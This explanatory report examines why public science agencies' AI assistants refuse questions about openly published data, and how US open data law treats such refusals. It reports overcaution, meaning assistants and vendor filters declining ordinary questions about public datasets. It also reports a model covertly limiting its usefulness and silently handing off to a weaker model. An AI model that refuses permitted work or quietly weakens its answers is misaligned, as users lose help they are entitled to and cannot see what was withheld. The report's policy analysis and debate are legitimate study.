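# Open Data Mandates and AI Refusals at Public Science Agencies

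## How an agency assistant comes to refuse a question about public data

Public science agencies are government bodies that collect scientific data and release much of it. In the United States they include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out medical research. Open data mandates legally require these agencies to publish their data for anyone to use, unless a stated exception applies. Many now also run agency assistants, which are AI chatbots or agents that staff or the public can question in plain language. Most of these assistants run on models from commercial companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build their models to limit what they say about certain topics, including dangerous biology.

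The two arrangements can conflict when someone can download a dataset from an agency's website but the agency's own assistant will not discuss it. That refusal might prevent harm, but it might also be a mistake, or in practice withhold something the law requires the agency to provide. A refusal here is any case of an assistant declining to answer, whether the model, a filter or an instruction caused it, and the cause matters a good deal.

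### How developers build an assistant on published data

Agencies publish data as downloadable files, as tables on a website, and through an API, which lets other programs request records directly. CDC publishes surveillance databases with counts of disease cases. NIH hosts GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences. The US legal term for such a collection is "data asset."

There are two common ways to build an assistant on top of public data. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the published pages into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The British government's general-purpose chatbot works this way (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). In the other method, which suits tables of numbers better, the model translates the question into database code, the database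 runs the code, and the model describes the result.

GOV.UK Chat covers government guidance rather than science, but its builders have published an unusually full account of how it works, so it is a good guide to the parts that any such assistant has.

Suppose an agency publishes a collection of influenza sequences, and a member of the public asks the agency's assistant how this season's sequences differ from last season's. Any of six layers can prevent an answer.

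| Layer | Who controls it | What the user sees when no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The agency, within the law | A missing record, a blank field or an old date |
| Search step | The agency | "Nothing found", or part of an answer and a link |
| System prompt and agency checks | The agency | A polite note that the question is out of scope |
| Trained model | The AI vendor | A sentence declining to help, or an answer without the detail |
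| Vendor filter | The AI vendor, sometimes the cloud host too | A delay, an error, an empty reply, or a reply from another model |
| User's access level | The vendor and the agency | A login page, a blocked account, or less than a colleague gets |

**Dataset.** The influenza question may fail before it reaches any AI because the records are missing. The Scientist's *Nearly Half of Once Frequently Updated CDC Databases Are Now Outdated* reported that by October 2025, 46 percent of the CDC surveillance databases that the agency used to update monthly had fallen behind. This is not strictly a refusal, since no model, filter or instruction caused it, but a user of the assistant may have no way to know that.

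An assistant can only find what its builders put in the search index, and they may leave out a lot. GOV.UK holds over 700,000 pages. According to DSIT's official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the team filters these down to about 100,000 before any search runs, mainly to exclude personal data and secondarily to exclude content it considers unsuitable for a chatbot. Roughly six in seven published pages are therefore open to anyone with a browser but unavailable to the government's own assistant. If a science agency left its sequence tables out of the index, its assistant would likewise show no knowledge of data on the agency's own website.

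**System prompt and agency checks.** The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's question. The Government Digital Service says that in GOV.UK Chat these instructions limit answers to published guidance. A routing step also sorts incoming questions, so that requests for personal advice and requests for information get different kinds of response. The agency adds its own guardrails, which are training, filters or instructions meant to stop certain outputs, both before and after the model writes. Some of these are crude. DSIT says that the system rejects any question containing an email address, a phone number or a card number, and that it treats any unbroken run of 16 digits as a card number. An influenza question that quoted a 16-digit sample number would presumably be rejected because of the number alone.

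**Trained model.** From this stage on, the vendor has control. A model may decline in a sentence, but OpenAI considers a flat yes or no a poor fit for dual-use subjects, which have legitimate uses but can also help someone cause serious harm. With GPT-5, it moved to "safe-completions", training the model to be as helpful as its safety policy allows. For a dual-use question, that can mean a high-level answer without actionable detail. This kind of refusal is probably the hardest to notice. The person asking about influenza could get a sound paragraph on how the virus changes from year to year and never learn that the assistant had withheld a comparison of the actual records.

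A **vendor filter** is a separate classifier that the AI company runs alongside the model. It can block a request before the model writes anything or cut an answer off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a request blocked at the outset returns a technically successful response with no content, a code marking it as a refusal, and usually a category. The "bio" category covers requests that could enable biological harm, and the company warns that beneficial life-science work can trigger it too. Anthropic notes elsewhere that the response carries the same refusal code when the model itself declines. The category tells a developer which classifier blocked the request. It goes to the agency's software, and the agency decides whether to show it to the public.

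When the filter blocks a question to one of Anthropic's most capable public models, Anthropic may pass it to a less capable model, which answers instead. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can slow a response, which may then continue or not appear at all. It adds that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

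Sometimes a cloud host adds its own filter. According to guidance on a Microsoft support forum, most customers of its Azure cloud service cannot fully switch off the default filter on OpenAI models without special approval. On the same forum, Rota (2026), who was building a public-health information system, reported that safe requests kept failing with a bare error code. A Microsoft support worker traced the errors to the built-in filter. One developer's report doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that the error can provide little information about its cause.

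Two people can get different answers to the same question from the same model, depending on their access level. OpenAI lets eligible researchers at approved organisations apply for Trusted Access in biology, a programme with looser guardrails. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI says that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and that an organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk thresholds first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation, but this is optional. A public agency that doesn't use identifiers could therefore lose its assistant for all users because of a few users' requests.

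The agency writes the rules for the dataset, the search step and the system prompt. If it dislikes how the trained model or the vendor's filter behaves, it can switch vendors, apply for looser settings or accept the behavior.

### Assistants for staff and assistants for the public

The best-known assistants at US science agencies are for employees. CDC says that more than 10,000 of its staff have held over 3 million chats with its chatbot, and that its centres and programmes can connect their own data and build customised assistants. According to an inventory entry from its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), the chatbot runs on OpenAI models hosted in Azure (HHS's *ChatCDC*). According to a companion HHS entry, internal CDC guidance governs the chatbot's use and individual centres may set their own policies, so the rules can differ within the agency.

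NIH launched ChIRP as a pilot on 7 January 2025. Waxman's *ChIRP* described a commercial model, then GPT-4o, running inside NIH's secure environment so that staff could use it on unpublished results and de-identified clinical data. The model had no special training for biomedical topics. HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) confirms that ChIRP is closed to the public. Staff sign in with NIH credentials and select their role, and the system records every exchange.

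NIH scientists can also use other companies' tools. The National Cancer Institute's *Generative AI Resources Available to NIH Researchers* lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. But HHS can narrow the choice. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reported that the department had told employees to stop using Claude while ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available. Such a decision also determines which company's guardrails apply to a government scientist's questions.

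HHS rules for these tools mainly cover what staff enter. For ChatGPT, the department prohibits entering personal, health, classified and pre-decisional information, among other things. These restrictions keep sensitive information from the vendor, but they don't address cases where a vendor's guardrail blocks a scientist from getting public information.

An agency knows who is using its staff assistant. It can check a person's job and training, and can in principle seek wider access for a virologist than for a press officer. An assistant on a public website usually has to treat everyone as a stranger.

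A recent public example is the chatbot that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, built directly on an open collection and documented well. OPM is not a science agency, and its data pose no biological hazard. OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) date the launch of the chatbot, Federal Workforce Data Chat (FWD Chat), to 7 October 2026. It runs on GPT-5.6, a model family that OpenAI opened to government users that August, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). The model turns each question into a query in SQL, a standard database language, and a panel under the answer shows how the system produced it.

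FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the chatbot leaves out data behind some charts on OPM's website, such as those on administrative leave and recruitment, because OPM does not publish those figures as individual records. The chatbot also cannot yet combine tables. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the agency built it to report the data without commentary or policy recommendations. Bernhard Kluger, a former OPM official, complained that it could not give the number of probationary employees (those newly hired or promoted) the government terminated in 2025.

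That last question is politically sensitive because the administration had used the category for mass dismissals. The failure could equally come from a deliberate block, a missing field, or an answer that needs two tables at once, and users can't tell which from outside. Some of these gaps may close, since Starr told FedScoop that the team was watching unanswered questions to decide what to improve, and OPM plans to connect the tool to the administration's wider America.gov chatbot.

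People who can't get an answer from FWD Chat can still get the data without it. The site's front page, OPM's *Federal workforce data, open to everyone*, lets anyone build and export tables on employment, hiring and departures. Since July 2026, OPM has also offered the same records through an API that requires no login. However, the November release lacked about 10,000 records on current employees from parts of the military, and OPM redacts some fields.

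### Access and assistance

Access means being able to obtain the data, while assistance means help with finding, explaining, combining or applying it. FWD Chat's users had full access to the published files but got inconsistent assistance with them. With personnel statistics, the difference mostly affects convenience, but with biological data it can matter much more. Three requests about one open collection of virus sequences illustrate this.

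A user might ask the assistant to fetch a particular record. The assistant then provides little more than access, as a search box and a download button would. If it refuses, the user loses a few minutes and the record is no safer.

A user might instead ask for a summary of how two groups of records differ, as in the influenza question. The collection contains all the data needed, but someone has to produce the explanation. A virologist could do that with free software in an afternoon, but a local reporter or a schoolteacher probably could not, so for them a refusal is almost the same as losing access to the data.

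A user might also ask the assistant to combine the records with published papers and other sources, and to plan laboratory work from the result. The assistant would then be supplying something that no agency had published. Nearly everyone asking would want a better diagnostic test or a vaccine, but a harmful project might begin with a similar request. Anthropic's description of its "bio" category mentions dangerous lab methods, so it fits these requests far better than it fits fetching a record. However, a filter classifies a request by its wording, and a summary of differences between viruses can use much the same vocabulary as a laboratory plan.

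An open data mandate plainly covers the records, but it is less clear whether it covers a summary or plan that an assistant produces from them. Opinions fall roughly into three groups. Some think the assistant should answer from whatever the agency publishes, because the agency settled the question of risk when it released the data. Others think a model may decline to help with data that stays public, because skilled help can add a danger that the records alone do not carry. A third group thinks that if data is too dangerous for an assistant to discuss, the agency should restrict the dataset, openly and under the law, rather than the model.

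## What open data law requires and when it allows withholding

No US court has ruled on whether a refusal by an agency's AI assistant counts as withholding public data. The relevant statutes all predate these assistants and cover which records an agency must list, which it must publish, and on what grounds it may withhold them. The legal answer therefore depends mostly on whether a refusal stops people from getting the records or only from getting help with them.

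Three statutes matter most. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The 1995 version of the Paperwork Reduction Act sets agencies' duties for information they publish on their own initiative. The OPEN Government Data Act, enacted in January 2019, adds rules for datasets.

### The OPEN Government Data Act

The Act sorts government data into nested categories and attaches different duties to each.

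| Category | Meaning | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data asset | "a collection of data elements or data sets that may be grouped together" | List it in the agency's inventory and keep it in an open format |
| Public data asset | A data asset, or part of one, that the government has released or may release, including anything it would have to disclose under FOIA | Keep it machine-readable and under an open licence, and consider it for the federal catalogue |
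| Open government data asset | A public data asset that is machine-readable, available in an open format, built on an open standard, and free of restrictions on reuse other than intellectual property rights | Agencies submit public data assets to the catalogue in this form |

An open format is a file type, such as CSV, that works on any system and costs the public nothing. An open licence guarantees that anyone may copy, share and adapt the data for free.

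The inventory has to cover every data asset an agency holds, except those on national security systems. Each entry includes any determination the agency has made about whether FOIA exempts the data from disclosure and, where practicable, any restriction on access or use. The inventories feed the federal data catalogue on Data.gov. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) describes the site as mainly a directory, with the files usually stored on agency websites. The same report notes that the definitions leave agencies a good deal of discretion over what to list.

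Someone whose influenza question got no answer can check the agency's inventory, which should show whether the sequence collection exists and whether the agency claims an exemption for it.

The Act probably doesn't cover the answer itself. It defines data as "recorded information", and an answer the assistant never wrote isn't recorded. Even a finished answer would rarely qualify as a data asset, because White House guidance limits the term to structured collections with some logical grouping, such as a table or a database of images.

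### The presumption of openness in M-25-05

That guidance is memorandum M-25-05, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, by Young (2025), director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it on 15 January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed that the memorandum stayed in effect under the next administration, and the service's 2026 report still treats it as the governing guidance.

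Young asks agencies to decide two things about a dataset, the first being whether it is eligible for release. A dataset is eligible if the law permits its release and at least one of three conditions holds: the agency has already lawfully published it, a law requires publication, or the agency would hand it over in response to a FOIA request. An exemption makes data ineligible only if the agency is prepared to use it.

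Agencies then decide whether the dataset is *appropriate* for the federal catalogue by weighing the public interest against risks to national security, information security, privacy, intellectual property and contracts. The presumption favours release, and "in case of doubt, openness should prevail." If only part of a dataset is risky, the agency should remove as little as possible, publish the rest and explain the gap in its inventory.

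A dataset can pass the eligibility test and still be unsuitable for the catalogue, but people can request it under FOIA. Data that fails the test may be accessible in other ways. For example, researchers can apply to use certain confidential statistics, and an agency can sometimes blur or aggregate a sensitive dataset until it is safe to publish.

An agency worried about a collection of virus sequences therefore has several lawful options short of full publication, although it needs a valid ground for each. The memorandum does not mention publishing a dataset in full and then having a chatbot decline to discuss it. That omission doesn't make the practice illegal, but if the agency put the dataset in the catalogue, it has already, at least on paper, weighed the risks and decided in favor of release.

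### The mosaic effect

The mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined, is the strongest legal support for caution about combining data. Young requires agencies to consider this effect before they release potentially sensitive information. They must check whether combining the information with other public data "in any medium and from any source" could identify a person or pose a security concern.

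Most of the memorandum's detail on this concerns privacy. A hospital dataset without names may still identify a patient if someone compares it with a local news report. The statute extends the same reasoning to security, so an agency could in principle apply it to biology. A set of sequences might be harmless alone but more worrying when combined with a published paper on laboratory methods.

This rule is hard to apply to an assistant. An agency applies it to a dataset before release and can redact, alter or withhold data, whereas an assistant combines sources that are already public. An agency could reasonably argue that AI has made combining sources easier, so its next review should assume a reader with a capable assistant. But that argument is about what to publish, and it gives the agency no separate power to publish everything and then limit what people do with it.

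Courts have accepted mosaic reasoning mainly in national security cases. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the identities of researchers and institutions partly because small details can help a foreign intelligence service assemble a larger picture. The Court has also protected the "practical obscurity" of scattered personal records. Neither line of cases involved data that the agency itself was still publishing.

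### What FOIA exempts

FOIA has nine exemptions, and under the OPEN Government Data Act they also mark the outer limit of what agencies have to publish. They cover:

- classified national security information
- internal personnel rules and practices
- information that another statute protects
- trade secrets and confidential business information
- privileged communications within government
- personal privacy
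- law enforcement records, where release would cause certain harms
- reports on the supervision of banks
- geological information about wells

The Freedom of Information Act has no exemption for dangerous information as such. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the Navy's use of the exemption for personnel rules to withhold data and maps about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The Navy feared that the information could help someone set off a disaster. The Court held that the exemption covers only matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, however dangerous the information, and noted that the government could look to other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one.

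For hazardous biology, that leaves two main routes: an agency with classification authority can classify the information, or Congress can protect it by statute. The executive order on classification bars classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Congress has protected records of which laboratories hold the most dangerous pathogens, but that law covers registration details, not scientific findings about the organisms. Congress also restricted some chemical-accident data in 1999.

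Even when an exemption applies, a 2016 amendment to FOIA generally allows an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, give reasons for a denial and explain how to appeal. If the requester sues, the agency bears the burden of justifying the withholding. A chatbot's "I can't help with that" provides none of these safeguards, which is a good reason not to treat it as a lawful substitute for a FOIA denial.

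FOIA might also help people find out why an assistant refuses. A system prompt that agency staff wrote and stored would ordinarily be an agency record, so anyone could request it, subject to the exemptions. The vendor's filter is harder to obtain because the agency may not have a copy, and the company could claim that any documentation is confidential business information.

### Equitable access and the ban on restricting reuse

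The Paperwork Reduction Act requires each agency to give people "timely and equitable access" to its public information (44 U.S.C. § 3506(d)). Public information here means anything the agency makes available to the public, in any form. When the agency provides it electronically, equitable access includes access to the underlying data.

The same section requires an agency to give adequate notice before it starts, substantially changes or ends a significant information product. Unless a statute specifically authorises it, an agency also may not set up an "exclusive, restricted, or other distribution arrangement" that interferes with timely and equitable availability, or restrict or regulate how the public uses, resells or republishes the information.

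A refusal probably doesn't restrict use by itself. Someone who downloads the influenza sequences can analyse them with any software, including another company's AI. If the agency's terms of service prohibited people from loading the downloaded file into an AI model, they would restrict use, and the agency would need a statute to support the prohibition.

### Releasing records and answering questions

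FOIA gives people a right to existing records. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court said that the law does not compel agencies to write new explanations, and lower courts have since rejected requests that are really questions. Typing a question into a chatbot does not normally start a FOIA request, because a requester has to follow the agency's published procedure.

The boundary is less clear for databases. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2021), which concerned a request for statistics from a government database of traced guns, a federal appeals court in California held that running a query to pull out a subset of existing data does not create a new record. Some assistants, such as OPM's personnel chatbot, turn questions into database code. If one refuses to run a simple query, it is declining something that FOIA may require the agency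 to do on a formal request. FOIA probably doesn't require the agency to write a paragraph of interpretation.

The closest thing in US law to a duty to help is a clause that the OPEN Government Data Act added to section 3506(d). It requires agencies to engage the public in using public data assets, including by "assisting the public in expanding the use" of them. Young's memorandum implements this through consultation, technical assistance, partnerships and a named contact who handles complaints. An agency could fairly describe a data assistant as part of this work. But the duty is general, so a person would have difficulty using it to demand an answer to a particular question.

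The three requests from the previous section therefore have different legal standing. The law strongly protects fetching a sequence record, because that is access to a record. It encourages explaining how two groups of records differ, which is assistance. No open data statute entitles anyone to a laboratory plan that combines the records with other sources.

### Public access to funded research

Separate rules cover work by outside scientists with federal grants. Since July 2025, NIH has required researchers it funds to deposit accepted papers in PubMed Central, its free archive, for release on the day of publication. Before then, publishers could impose a delay of up to a year. The change followed a 2022 White House memorandum that asked all research agencies to end such delays and to make the data behind published papers publicly available.

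The rules for sharing data are looser than those for papers. Since January 2023, NIH has required most applicants whose projects generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing it, but researchers may limit sharing for justified ethical, legal or technical reasons. These rules bind researchers mostly through the terms of their grants and don't mention AI assistants. Still, they steadily increase the number of public papers that an assistant can combine with an agency's own records.

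### The lawsuits over data removed in 2025

The best evidence of how courts would treat a refusal comes from lawsuits over web pages that federal agencies removed in early 2025. On 20 January, President Trump ordered agencies to remove material promoting what the order called "gender ideology". Nine days later, OPM gave them until 5 p.m. on 31 January to take any such content off their public websites. Without advance notice, CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed pages and datasets on subjects such as HIV, contraception, youth health and clinical trial design.

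Doctors for America, an association of physicians and medical trainees, sued on 4 February. A week later, in *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, Judge Bates (2025) ordered the agencies to restore the material by midnight. He found that HHS and CDC had probably broken the Paperwork Reduction Act's notice rule. He also found that all three agencies had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency did not give adequate reasons. He said he did not need to decide the doctors' other argument, that the removals denied "timely and equitable access".

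The government argued that doctors could still find some of the pages in the Wayback Machine, a private archive of old websites. Bates was not persuaded, because the archive doesn't capture everything, its copies don't appear in search engines, and a doctor would need to know the address of the missing page. He was deciding whether the doctors would suffer irreparable harm, not what equitable access means, but his reasoning also applies to assistants, since a copy may be of little use to someone who can't find it.

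The plaintiffs then widened the case, and San Francisco joined them. Doctors for America's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) had three counts. Count I claimed that OPM had no authority to order the removals. Count II claimed that the health agencies had directly violated the Paperwork Reduction Act's requirements on notice and equitable access, as well as legal duties specific to statistical agencies. Count III claimed that the removal policy was arbitrary.

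In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a final order on 2 July 2025, ruling for the plaintiffs on Counts I and III and for the government on Count II. Judge Bates cancelled the OPM memo and the HHS directive that followed it, and ordered the agencies to restore the pages the plaintiffs relied on. According to Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* (2025), his opinion described "government officials acting first and thinking later". He criticised the agencies for deleting whole pages when they could have removed a word or a sentence, and for ignoring the reliance they had encouraged over decades.

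Law&Crime called the government's win on Count II a bit hollow, since the plaintiffs got their pages back anyway. But that win matters a great deal to anyone hoping to challenge a chatbot, because Count II contained the claims that came closest to a right of access. The plaintiffs won because officials had exceeded their authority and hadn't given reasons.

The government did not appeal by the deadline, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*. The agencies then reviewed 222 pages that the plaintiffs had listed. Public Citizen's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, from the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the last status report, in December 2025, showed that the agencies had restored everything they had unlawfully taken down. The agencies had put disclaimers on restored pages calling the content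 inaccurate, and Bates held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the disclaimers, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury a court needs before it can hear a claim.

Less than three weeks later, another judge of the same court gave the Paperwork Reduction Act more force. OMB had taken down a public database showing how it releases money to agencies in instalments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) held that the removal violated the Act's duty to disseminate information, although the claim about notice failed. But Congress had specifically ordered OMB to post each document online within two business days, as the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted. Few scientific datasets are covered by a law like that. The government appealed, and in April 2026 Public Citizen (2026) was still defending the ruling on the Paperwork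 Reduction Act.

In the case most like a dispute over an AI assistant, four environmental groups sued over the removal of web tools, including the Environmental Protection Agency's EJScreen, that compiled environmental information and presented it to the public. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sierra Club v. EPA*, the court dismissed the suit on 11 March 2026 because the groups lacked standing. Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Lawsuit Over Deleted Climate Mapping Tools Tossed* (2026) quotes the court as denying that such groups had "any entitlement to receive that information in a particular form".

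The ruling suggests who would have trouble suing over a refusal. An advocacy group whose work becomes a little harder may lack standing, while a doctor who loses time with patients might have it, since Bates accepted that injury. The court did not decide whether agencies may lawfully delete such tools.

### If the file stays downloadable

Suppose the agency's assistant refuses to compare two seasons of influenza sequences, but the complete file can be downloaded from the same website. The refusal is very probably not withholding in the legal sense. The agency has published the data in an open format and listed it in the catalogue, and anyone may reuse it. The agency also has not denied a FOIA request.

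Critics have a serious objection to the policy, but a weak legal claim, if they argue that access isn't "equitable" when only people who can write code can understand the file. The statute's wording emphasises access to underlying data, and most agencies published files for years without explaining them. No court has held that equitable access includes equal help with analysis.

If the agency tells its assistant to avoid a topic for no stated reason, or to favour one political view, someone might still challenge the instruction as arbitrary under the APA. The challenger would have to show that the instruction was a final decision with legal consequences and that it injured them. This would be much harder than the doctors' case, because the OPM memo was an express order to remove pages.

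### If the assistant has replaced the search page

If the agency retires its search page and file list, and people can reach the sequences only by asking the assistant, then the assistant cuts off access to a record when it declines to fetch it. In that case, there is a strong case for calling the refusal a withholding.

Several of the rules above then apply. Closing the search page would probably count as substantially changing or ending a significant information product, so the agency would have to give notice. An assistant that blocks lawful requests for records could be a restricted distribution arrangement that interferes with equitable availability. Young also tells agencies to remove inappropriate barriers to open data "whether they were intentionally or accidentally implemented", which would cover a guardrail that blocks data by accident as well as one that does so by design. Her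 examples include compulsory registration and usage limits.

If the old web addresses still work, the government could reply that the data remains public and only the way to reach it has changed. Bates's comments on the Wayback Machine weaken that argument, while the dismissal of the suit over the environmental tools gives it some support. No court has decided this question for an AI assistant, and much would depend on whether an ordinary user could still find the file.

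An agency can remedy this at little cost by keeping a plain list of files next to the chatbot. Young similarly allows agencies to limit how fast software can pull records through an API, for security reasons, but says another way to get the data should be available as appropriate. OPM already offers downloads and an API alongside its own chatbot. With such a list, a refusal to *explain* a record would again affect only the service users receive, not their access to the data.

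### If the vendor's filter caused the refusal

The open data statutes place their duties on agencies, and an agency can't shed them by hiring a company. For data access, an agency therefore has a poor defence if it says that it wanted its assistant to answer but the vendor's filter intervened. Young similarly argues that a database an agency obtains through a contract can be a data asset even if a private party owns the contents.

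The vendor's policy isn't a legal exemption either. M-25-05 lets agencies consider contracts when they decide what to put in the catalogue, but this concerns agreements that publication would breach, such as a licence for purchased data. A company's rule about what its model will discuss doesn't make the agency's sequences confidential.

The agency is probably responsible if the filter blocks the only way to get a record. But if people can still download the file, the filter has blocked only help with it, and the agency probably hasn't broken any open data law. The same would be true if the agency's own system prompt had caused the refusal.

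The vendor's involvement matters more for what a court could review. The APA applies to agency decisions, and a classifier's blocking of a single question is hard to describe as an agency's considered decision, particularly if no official knew about it. A challenger would do better to attack the agency's choice to deploy the product without another route to the data, or a decision to leave the filter in place after complaints. Bates set aside policies that ignored the public's reliance on federal health data, and an agency that never checked how a filter treats its own datasets might be open to similar criticism, though this is also untested. Procurement rules determine how much control an agency can demand from a vendor.

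### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 also covers existing documents. Public bodies do not have to create new ones, or provide extracts if that takes disproportionate effort beyond a simple operation. The directive encourages publication that is "open by design and by default" and requires public bodies to release certain high-value datasets, such as weather and environmental data, free and in machine-readable form. Conditions on reuse must be objective, proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified by a public interest, and exclusive arrangements are largely banned. The directive leaves the right of access mostly to national law, so whether a refusal counts as withholding could vary by country. For publicly funded research data, its principle is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which gives national policies more explicit room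 for security concerns than the US presumption does.

British law comes closer to a duty of assistance. Under section 16 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, public authorities must give reasonable advice and assistance to people who make requests or plan to. They must help with the request itself, such as by narrowing it or finding the right office, but they do not have to analyze the data. Section 38 adds an exemption that US law lacks, for information whose release would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety, if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. An authority could invoke that section for a hazardous dataset, but it would have to do so openly and in response to a request. A question to a chatbot will rarely qualify as a request, because the Act requires one to be in writing and to include the person's name and an address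 for the reply.

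## The case that the assistant should answer from whatever the agency publishes

Open data law mostly protects access to records and leaves agencies fairly free to let an assistant decline to explain them. People who think the assistant should answer anyway therefore have to argue that answering is better policy. Librarians, open-government groups, university associations and critics of cautious AI models have supplied parts of that case, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, has drafted a contract clause against refusals. Few of them had science agencies' assistants in mind, so applying their arguments here takes some extrapolation. The librarians were mostly writing about libraries and government documents, the universities about research secrecy, and the critics about commercial chatbots.

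### The agency has already weighed the risk

1. The law makes the agency responsible for deciding whether its data is safe to release.
2. When the agency publishes a dataset, it has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.
3. A guardrail that blocks discussion of the dataset applies a second judgement, which nobody with legal authority made and which users usually can't see or appeal.
4. Therefore the assistant should answer.

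The first premise is fairly secure. The Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit that promotes the use of government data, welcomed the 2025 White House guidance partly because the guidance requires agencies to set up processes for deciding when they can safely share data. The third premise applies better to a vendor's filter than to a system prompt, since agency staff may have written the prompt.

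Critics of AI companies have objected most strongly to judgements that users can't see. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a policy of covertly limiting its usefulness for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company reversed this a day later, after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users would now see when a weaker model had taken over. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal altogether. Lambert complained in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic trusted only itself to mediate advanced AI research. The dispute didn't involve public data, but a scientist who unknowingly gets a weakened answer about an agency's dataset would have the same grounds for complaint.

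Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist and sponsored by an AI company, argues that because all technology is dual-use, anyone who wants to restrict a new tool should have to show that it is unusually dangerous. Anthropic bases its restrictions partly on biological tests whose contents outsiders can't inspect, whereas an official is at least responsible for an agency's decision to publish.

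### National Security Decision Directive 189

The US government adopted a similar principle for research in September 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, or National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson had concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this.

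The directive makes classification the means of controlling fundamental research, which is basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Before awarding a grant or contract, an agency must decide whether the work needs classifying, and it must review its awards periodically. If the agency doesn't classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, except where a statute provides otherwise. The scientific community "fought hard for this policy", according to Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*.

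NSDD-189 supports the prior-publication argument because it generally lets officials either classify a finding or leave it unrestricted. If a government chatbot won't discuss an unclassified finding, that finding is restricted without being classified.

But the directive doesn't settle the matter, because it limits restrictions on doing and reporting research and doesn't oblige anyone to help a reader understand the results. Routine counts of disease cases may not be fundamental research. The directive also makes an exception for statutes, and the Congressional Research Service lists several that let the government restrict scientific information, including the Atomic Energy Act and a 2002 law on bioterrorism. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

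NSDD-189 appears to remain in force. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, asked for a formal reaffirmation early in George W. Bush's presidency, and Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, gave one in November 2001. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy to its officials in a 2008 memorandum, reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. No later president appears to have revoked it, though any president could, because it is a directive and not a statute.

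Some current disputes are about whom scientists may work with. McKenzie reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (December 2026) that research organisations still objected to the National Science Foundation's proposed limits on international partnerships, even though the agency had dropped some of its most controversial proposals.

### Publication decisions that predate capable AI

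The prior-publication argument is weakest at its second premise. An official who approved a set of virus sequences in 2015 was thinking of readers with ordinary software, and couldn't have weighed the help a 2026 model can give. In some cases nobody weighed the risk at all. GenBank accepts sequences from laboratories around the world, and its staff check them mainly for quality.

Anthropic claims in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, agencies published some of their data under assumptions that no longer hold. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but the possibility is serious enough that supporters of this view have to concede it.

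They can't avoid the concession by saying that a laboratory plan goes beyond what the agency published. NIH publishes papers as well as sequences, and an assistant might be able to assemble a plan from those alone.

Supporters of this position can still argue that if a decision is outdated, the agency should review it, rather than a vendor deciding on its behalf. Anthropic's account gives them some support. The company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Two months later, it cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its own testing. The early refusals therefore reflected the release schedule as well as a view about danger, and were not based on a review of any agency's dataset. After the update, Fable 5 still passed virology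 requests to the weaker model.

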